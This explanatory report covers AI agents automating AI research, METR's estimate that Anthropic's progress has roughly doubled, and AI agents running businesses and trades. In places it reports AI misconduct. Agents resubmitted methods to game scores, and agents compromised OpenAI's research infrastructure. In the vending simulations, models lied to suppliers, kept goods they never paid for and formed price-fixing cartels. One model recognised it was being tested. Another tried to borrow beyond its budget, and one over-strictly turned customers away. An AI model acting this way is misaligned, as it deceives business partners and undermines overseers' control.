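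For comparison, 28 researchers each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one of the same problems. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

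The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents could learn from every result. The researchers submitted about four ideas for each problem, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved the model without damaging its abilities, so the agents had little to beat. They needed 8.6 hours on the other four.

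But a company choosing how to spend its money may not care whether the contest was fair. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while they paid the researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours came to about $960, plus the cost of the chips, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

A second experiment is more directly about research taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, probably because each test took only half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and that fixing them would take far longer runs.

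The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent tuned the data against the same automated audit that produced the score. This is a small piece of recursive self-improvement, since a model did part of the work on a more capable one. However, the work improved the stronger model's behavior, which doesn't speed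 up the next round of research unless the model also becomes more capable.

### Can Claude choose the next step better than a researcher?

Anthropic has also tested models' judgement in work that has no score to improve. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open question with Claude, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea.

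Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure could be off by about nine points either way by chance, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. When it ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every move were either wrong or strong, a model that won 64% of the time against wrong moves and 20% against strong ones would beat the researcher overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's moves were wrong. Researchers at a leading company are probably not wrong that often.

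A model like this could still be useful for second opinions, but the researcher would have to know when to ask for one, and people on a detour usually don't realize they are on one. The test also covers only small decisions within an investigation. When choosing between two whole research proposals in the TASTE test, the best models did much worse than human experts.

### How much the agents decide

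The next-step test belongs at the lowest level of control, where an agent advises and a person decides. The models had even less influence than an adviser would, because they answered questions about sessions that had already finished.

Nearly all the other evidence belongs at the middle level, where agents act within limits that people set. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people chose the ten behaviours, the benchmarks, the time limit and the chip for each run. They also banned some methods, and another AI model checked each agent's code for violations before it could run. This division of labour is also common outside AI companies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to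 do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction.

Human supervision at this level can be quite thin: people still set the limits, but other AI systems do most of the enforcing. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out. That month it reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff look at about 50 of those.

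No disclosure shows agents working at the highest level, where they set their own limits. Anthropic found no work at level 5 of the Epoch AI scale, and even a level 5 agent might work within a budget that a person chose. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

Code records, running time and staff behaviour together provide strong evidence that agents now do much of the execution at these two companies. The evidence on the exact share is much weaker, because the only such figure comes from a company's own models. Evidence that agents choose research directions well is weaker still.

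### The measures that are still missing

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of AI research automation in March 2026, before most of these disclosures. The measures are meant to track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI progresses and whether people can still oversee the process. Public data now exist for several of them.

| Measure | What is public |
|---|---|
| 1. Scores on tests of AI research skills | A lot, from METR, the companies and others |
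| 2. Agents compared with people and with mixed teams | Some: Chen and colleagues compare agents with people, but not with mixed teams |
| 3. Whether oversight catches an agent told to sabotage research | Little: Anthropic's count of blocked actions leaves out what the monitor missed |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | A lot, in the reports companies publish with new models |
| 5. Gains in computing efficiency | Outside estimates |
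| 6. Staff views on productivity | Surveys by Anthropic and METR |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | General statements only |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Little: OpenAI's breakdown covers its agents' output |
| 9. Faults in AI's work that reviewers missed | Some: Anthropic's study of past bugs |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Some: OpenAI disclosed that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July |
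| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Little |
| 12. How companies divide their computing power | Some: Anthropic's split between safety and other research for one week |
| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | Little |
| 14. What agents may do without human approval | Little |

For measure 9, Anthropic examined the bugs behind past failures of its public website. It found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of them before release. Human reviewers had let those bugs through. Human review has also become a bottleneck at the company because there is much more code to read.

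Measures 11 and 13 would help to show whether agents are replacing researchers or only doing extra work that nobody had time for, which the code shares can't show. If agents were replacing researchers, a company could hire fewer researchers and spend more of its research budget on computing. If agents were only adding work, the number of researchers could hold steady while the amount of code grew. Neither measure is conclusive alone, since a company might also spend more on computing because chips have become more expensive.

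Measures 7 and 14 would show whether agents are moving up a level of control. Companies may not want to publish measure 7, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it in confidence, perhaps as an industry average. They think a list of what agents may do without approval is one of the easiest measures for a company to start with.

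## Has this made AI progress faster?

Agents could write most of a company's code without its models improving any faster. The extra work might go into things that hardly matter, or experiments that are ready to run might have to wait for chips. The direct test is to track the models' abilities over time. Outsiders usually can't do this because companies use their best models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. METR has come closest, in an assessment published on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

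### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half people working full time, spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. The team wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a shortage of something else would soon stop the speed-up from growing.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of the information it saw. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures on the efficiency of its algorithms, and records of the computing power it used for training. It also supplied staff numbers, surveys, counts of code and its spending on running agents. METR interviewed about 15 key staff members, but the most sensitive topics were off limits, and Anthropic withheld a few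 items it considered too sensitive.

METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. It worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. The scores at the centre of the assessment are therefore Anthropic's own.

### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

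Those scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against its date and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope afterwards. It could date each model by when most Anthropic employees got access, which puts models that were never released to the public on the same timeline as those that were.

Anthropic's later rate of progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so it made about two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) discusses a chart on which the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier trend at about 15.

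Anthropic had already reported a smaller speed-up, 1.7, in the technical document released with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October, so public releases alone don't show the newest part of the trend.

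The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of test difficulty. When METR varied the analysis, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well.

Claude Mythos Preview makes the pace of progress particularly hard to judge. It scored so far above earlier models that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined whether Anthropic had simply trained a much larger model. If so, progress could slow again with later models. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection to METR's result. As Rodriguez reports it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the pace is only about 1.4 times the old one after allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos.

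The unreleased models kept improving on Mythos Preview at a fast pace, which is evidence against a jump alone. In dprkay's charts, a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. Both alternatives show faster progress, so the dispute over this chart is mostly about whether the speed-up is nearer 1.5 or 2 times.

The speed-up was also lower, at 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have started from an unusually low point and been catching up with its rivals. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the comparison would understate the gain.

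A steeper trend line also does not show what caused the faster progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score from any company on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Agents could do very little AI research then. A near-doubling of the pace has therefore happened before for a different reason, and METR had to look for other evidence that AI caused this one.

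### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR could confidently rule out increased computing power for training as the reason the scores began to rise faster. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but that growth did not speed up.

Hiring, new data and research breakthroughs are harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. According to Rodriguez, the other causes might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI being a cause, since the scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours.

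The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

In METR's interviews, staff said they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they try far more of them. One researcher said promising directions had come up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Interviewees said AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, and METR concluded that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. That fits Anthropic's index, on which Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision and did none of it autonomously. But researchers also described "signs of life", early cases suggesting that AI could soon make such contributions on its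 own.

The two headline figures combine into an estimate of the acceleration due to AI alone. If progress runs at r times the old rate, and AI causes a share s of the increase, then the pace with AI as the only change would be

1 + s × (r − 1)

With r = 1.9 and s = 0.8, this gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The other causes alone would have produced 1.18. If the causes multiply instead of adding, the answer is 1.9<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.67, so it is about 1.7 either way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also use 1.7. Anthropic's figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 is unrelated, because it estimated the whole speed-up from an earlier set of models.

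The result is sensitive to both inputs. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up due to AI, if AI causes 50% | Speed-up due to AI, if AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues for a share below 50%. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli had earlier checked METR's claim of a doubled pace against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. His later objection is about what caused the faster pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that does not cover the computing power researchers use for experiments. If AI lets each researcher test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give researchers more chips to test them on.

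Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works this out with a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. In the model, the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × R&D compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company also doubles the chips available for research, progress runs twice as fast. The extra labour alone would have made progress only 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46, times as fast, so AI would account for a little under half of the gain. Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this exact equation.

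The argument assumes that Anthropic bought the chips. This assumption is based on the company's incentives, because figures showing what it did are not public. AI also arguably deserves credit for some of the chips' effect, since without it researchers would have had fewer experiments ready to run on them. But Tadepalli's split is more useful for forecasting an intelligence explosion. If progress doubled only because chips doubled too, AI would speed up progress much less at a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing.

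METR found no significant shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its final view.

### Why METR's estimate could be too high or too low

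METR's team disagreed about the evidence, but most members settled on a speed-up of about two. They gave three reasons why the true figure might be lower. Factors other than AI may have contributed more to Anthropic's progress than METR allowed for. The AECI consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check, which agents do best on, so messier work may not have sped up as much. And Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

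The estimate could also be too low, for three reasons. Some of the growth rates METR examined had risen further in recent months, so an average over the whole year would understate the latest pace. Anthropic is still automating more research tasks, which could speed up progress again. Finally, AECI scores have at times grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in benchmark scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

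The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, as METR's own task suite is, and this can hide progress.

Of these reasons, the focus on checkable tasks matters most for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. A company's models could start improving twice as fast at well-specified problems while barely getting better at choosing good research directions. METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason, and had further doubts about how far the speed-up extends to broader work.

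### What the public can't check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions, how much access it had, and where those conclusions depended on missing evidence.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the table in which METR listed what it had seen but could not describe. The list includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would need these to judge the 80% share or the finding about bottlenecks, and without them the main evidence for both is METR's opinion.

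Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend better than the rest of METR's evidence. But according to Rodriguez, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has pointed out that the trend isn't the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, though it acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate could therefore be right even if Ord's objection to the chart is correct, but outsiders cannot weigh the two.

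Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". That concern is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere is one of the risks METR wants people to understand. But the redactions also leave Anthropic in control of the evidence about its own speed.

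Some facts about the process affect how far to trust METR's judgement. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These pressures would more naturally push METR towards findings that suit Anthropic, and a finding that a company has sped up more than it told the public does not obviously suit it.

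### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had given its public account in its August risk report, one of a series in which it assesses the dangers of its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's position at the time was that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that this help had doubled the speed.

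The factor of two matters because Anthropic has written it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling more dangerous models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the policy's two conditions for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By the time both conditions are met, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely.

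METR read both the public and private versions of the August report. According to Brinsa, the private version was much less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

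In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also wrote that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

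Some of the gap arises because the two sides measured different things. If METR's October figures are right, Anthropic's progress is about 1.9 times as fast as the old rate, and without AI it would be about 1.18 times as fast. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 divided by 1.18), so "not yet twice as fast as without AI" could still have been true in October. The policy instead applies the factor of two to overall progress, and AI only has to be the plausible cause.

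The two baselines also differ. Anthropic's policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared the present with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The speed-up would be smaller than 1.9 if measured against a faster period. Tadepalli's argument also complicates the second condition, since the policy does not count a speed-up that comes mainly from extra computing power.

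Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later version of the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says it has met the threshold, judging by both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company had not yet decided what follows from that.

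In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR complained that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research and overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point. Six months later, Anthropic was estimating that kind of acceleration.

### How much faster people work, and how much faster they feel

Staff at Anthropic report gains much larger than a doubling, and controlled experiments are the best check on such reports. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. According to its abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

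The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80, so they misjudged their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

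The slowdown finding is now out of date. The tools were much weaker than the agents of 2026, which can work for hours unattended, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing newer data on how AI speeds developers up. The gap between how fast developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked still matters, because nearly all the evidence about productivity inside AI companies comes from asking people.

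Survey answers have risen steeply. An earlier survey of heavy users at Anthropic gave a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold. The gap suggests that a few people gave very high answers. A LessWrong user, wunan, did not believe these figures because of METR's trial. In April 2026, staff reported about fourfold on average. By October, those with access to the most capable internal model reported about twelvefold, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

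The October figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated it as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are different from a company-wide speed-up. In its review of the February risk report, METR had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a negative one.

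The meaning of a fourfold gain is unclear. Under Redwood Research's strict interpretation, Anthropic's AI systems would be as useful to it as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and at the whiteboard as well as at the keyboard. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely. Staff who answer a quick poll may be thinking only of the tasks they give to Claude, which are the tasks where it helps most.

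Code output is a check that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. In METR's July note on researcher uplift, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. In the formula described earlier, a researcher's output scales with the quantity of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the job, eight times the code doubles output (8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2). If it is 40%, output rises about 2.3 times. Every model Kwa tried gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before agents wrote most of the code.

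Even when a productivity gain is real, progress speeds up by less. In Greenblatt's model, if the supply of chips stays the same, research labour that is four times as productive makes software progress 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1, times as fast. A twelvefold gain would make it about 3.9 times as fast. Overall progress would speed up less, because some of it comes from larger training runs. A fourfold gain would be compatible with METR's estimate that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, but a true twelvefold gain across all research work would be hard to reconcile with it. More likely, the staff reporting twelvefold gains achieve them on some tasks but not across all their work.

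## How much money do AI agents control?

AI agents now run small businesses, trade shares and buy online services. They mostly work at the middle level of control, with a budget that a person set.

Most of the evidence on how well AI agents spend money comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts agents in charge of businesses, some simulated and some real. The company also offers Pion, a platform for running organisations with agents, so it has a reason to make agents look capable. Most of its published results are unflattering to agents, which makes them easier to believe.

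### A year with a simulated vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, aiming to make as much profit as possible. It searches for suppliers, orders stock by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent has to stay organised throughout to do well.

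Andon Labs made this second version harder after running real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to swap the goods, reliable ones can go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. The table compares scores from September 2026 with the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn in a year, according to Epoch AI.

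| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

The human figure is a calculation ($206 a day for 302 days) rather than the score of a person who took the test, and a real person might do worse. The best model's score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000. METR's time horizons grow much faster, about sevenfold a year, but profits from one machine can't keep multiplying, however good the agent gets, because the machine can serve only so many customers.

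Some of the simulated money came from lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run it claimed to have a discount that its own supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games against other agents. A real business that behaved like this could lose its suppliers or end up in court, so these scores overstate what the same agents could earn outside the simulation. Lying is not necessary for a high score, though, since Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra doing it.

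Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was in a test and remembered details from the paper describing the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Its score may therefore reflect its belief that nothing was real rather than its ability to run a business.

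Larger simulated businesses are harder for agents to run. In June 2026, researchers at Princeton University published CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, and it has to infer how satisfied customers are from cancellations and complaints. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, most models went bankrupt, and a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. The agent pays its costs upfront and learns weeks later whether the spending worked, much like someone funding a research project.

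### Project Vend and the office machines

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a real vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office for an experiment called Project Vend. A Claude agent named Claudius ran the machine and sold snacks, custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. At first, Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and told people it was a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

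By August 2025, seven such machines were in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the agents made all business decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. People restocked the machines for a fee when an agent asked.

In a trial at the *Wall Street Journal* that December, two agents started with $1,000 and had full control of it. One ran a kiosk in the newsroom and the other acted as its chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* lists a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish among their purchases. Reporters also manipulated the kiosk's agent into giving away its entire stock. Any agent with a payment account could likewise face customers trying to empty it.

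The machines have since improved, if Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson is right. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him on the office business a year later: "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson gave no profit figures, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the simulation, where the best agent earns a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a person could. Office customers who can send requests over Slack may be easier to serve than strangers on a street.

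### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district on 10 April 2026, is a bigger test. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna was told simply to turn a profit.

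Luna found painters and contractors, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants, chose the stock and set prices and shifts. It ordered too many scented candles and at first scheduled too few staff for weekends. It also priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, when the normal price is $25.

People kept the legal responsibilities. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Andon Labs obtained the permits, employs the staff and handles personnel matters. When Luna cancels a shift, a person sorts out the pay. Andon Labs has also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

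The first employee the shop dismissed had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). After someone reminded it, Luna issued warnings and then recommended dismissal. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Luna therefore has the middle level of control over buying stock but the lowest level over dismissals.

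Felix Carson, a sales clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it felt almost as if he ran the shop himself while Luna kept a checklist (reprinted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Carson sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, such as when they would leave the shop floor unattended, but still calls it a decent manager.

The shop is losing money. In its first weeks Luna spent about $15,000 on stock and took about $2,000 in sales, its owners told Good Morning America. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), after five months about $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, revenue had reached about $20,000, and the AI model had also cost about $20,000. That revenue is about $130 a day, roughly a quarter of the $500 a day that Luna calculated it needed to break even. It would not cover the rent, which came to $37,500 over the same period. If Andon Labs pays for the model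 separately from Luna's budget, the total loss is closer to $60,000 than $40,000.

This is weak evidence about how well Luna runs a shop. A person selling candles and board games at that rent might also have lost money, and nobody ran a similar shop for comparison. The cost of the model is more informative. In the simulation, a year of model fees costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, a small fraction of what the agent earns. At the shop, the model costs as much as all the sales bring in. Running a physical shop involves constant messages with staff and suppliers, which an agent has to process even when nobody buys anything.

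Luna also applied for credit, according to bzh.life. If a lender had agreed, Luna could have spent more than the founders had allowed. This is the closest any of these agents has come to raising its own spending limit.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most recent test left out rent and staff. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave three models $1,000 for each of five businesses and told them to make a profit in 77 hours. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a website and email. The models chose what to sell, but had to follow a few rules, such as delivering within 24 hours and offering something customers couldn't get from a chatbot.

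Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. Total sales were $825.91 and total losses were $2,742, or 18% of the starting capital, not counting the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

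GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least. It bought little advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and turned away customers because it interpreted the delivery rule too strictly. Its $89 loss was smaller than the $203 lost by a more active competitor, but Astra did almost nothing, so the result doesn't show that it could run a business.

Claude Fable 5.2, the model that did badly in the simulation because it suspected a test, was the only one to sell steadily. Its products included energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that the funeral programmes lost the most, $503. The agent spent about $840 on them to get two sales worth $338. All 12 sales in the test came through Google advertisements. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while businesses run by people typically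 manage about 4%. If Fable had reached 4% and the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, its revenue would have been about $1,640, and its five businesses together would have lost about $70 instead of about $1,000.

That calculation supports Andon Labs' view that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The trial also lasted only three days, and a new business often loses money on advertising before it learns which advertisements work. Christmas shopping affected what people bought, too.

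### Investing

Computers have traded shares for decades, so a large volume of automated trading does not by itself show that AI agents are trading. Older trading algorithms follow rules or statistical models that people designed for that one purpose. An agent built on a language model can read company reports, write its own code and change its plan. The two overlap when someone asks an agent to write a trading program and then leaves the program running, because the agent stops making decisions once the program is finished. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes American amateurs both having AI write trading algorithms and handing their portfolios to agents.

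Brokerages have started to give AI agents access to client accounts. Scalable Capital, a Munich company with more than a million customers, lets clients connect their accounts to ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, which can analyse their holdings and place trades (Faridi, 2026, *Scalable Capital to Allow AI Agents to Manage Investment Portfolios*). The agent is only advising if the client confirms each trade, but it is at the middle level if the client gives it a general instruction such as "keep a fifth of my money in bonds".

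Moomoo, another online brokerage, has estimated that agents may make up 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026. Moomoo profits when clients trade, and its forecast is for volume, which can be far larger than the money involved. An agent that buys $1,000 of shares every morning and sells them every afternoon generates about $500,000 of volume over a year of 250 trading days. A few very active accounts could therefore produce 20% of volume while holding much less than 20% of clients' money.

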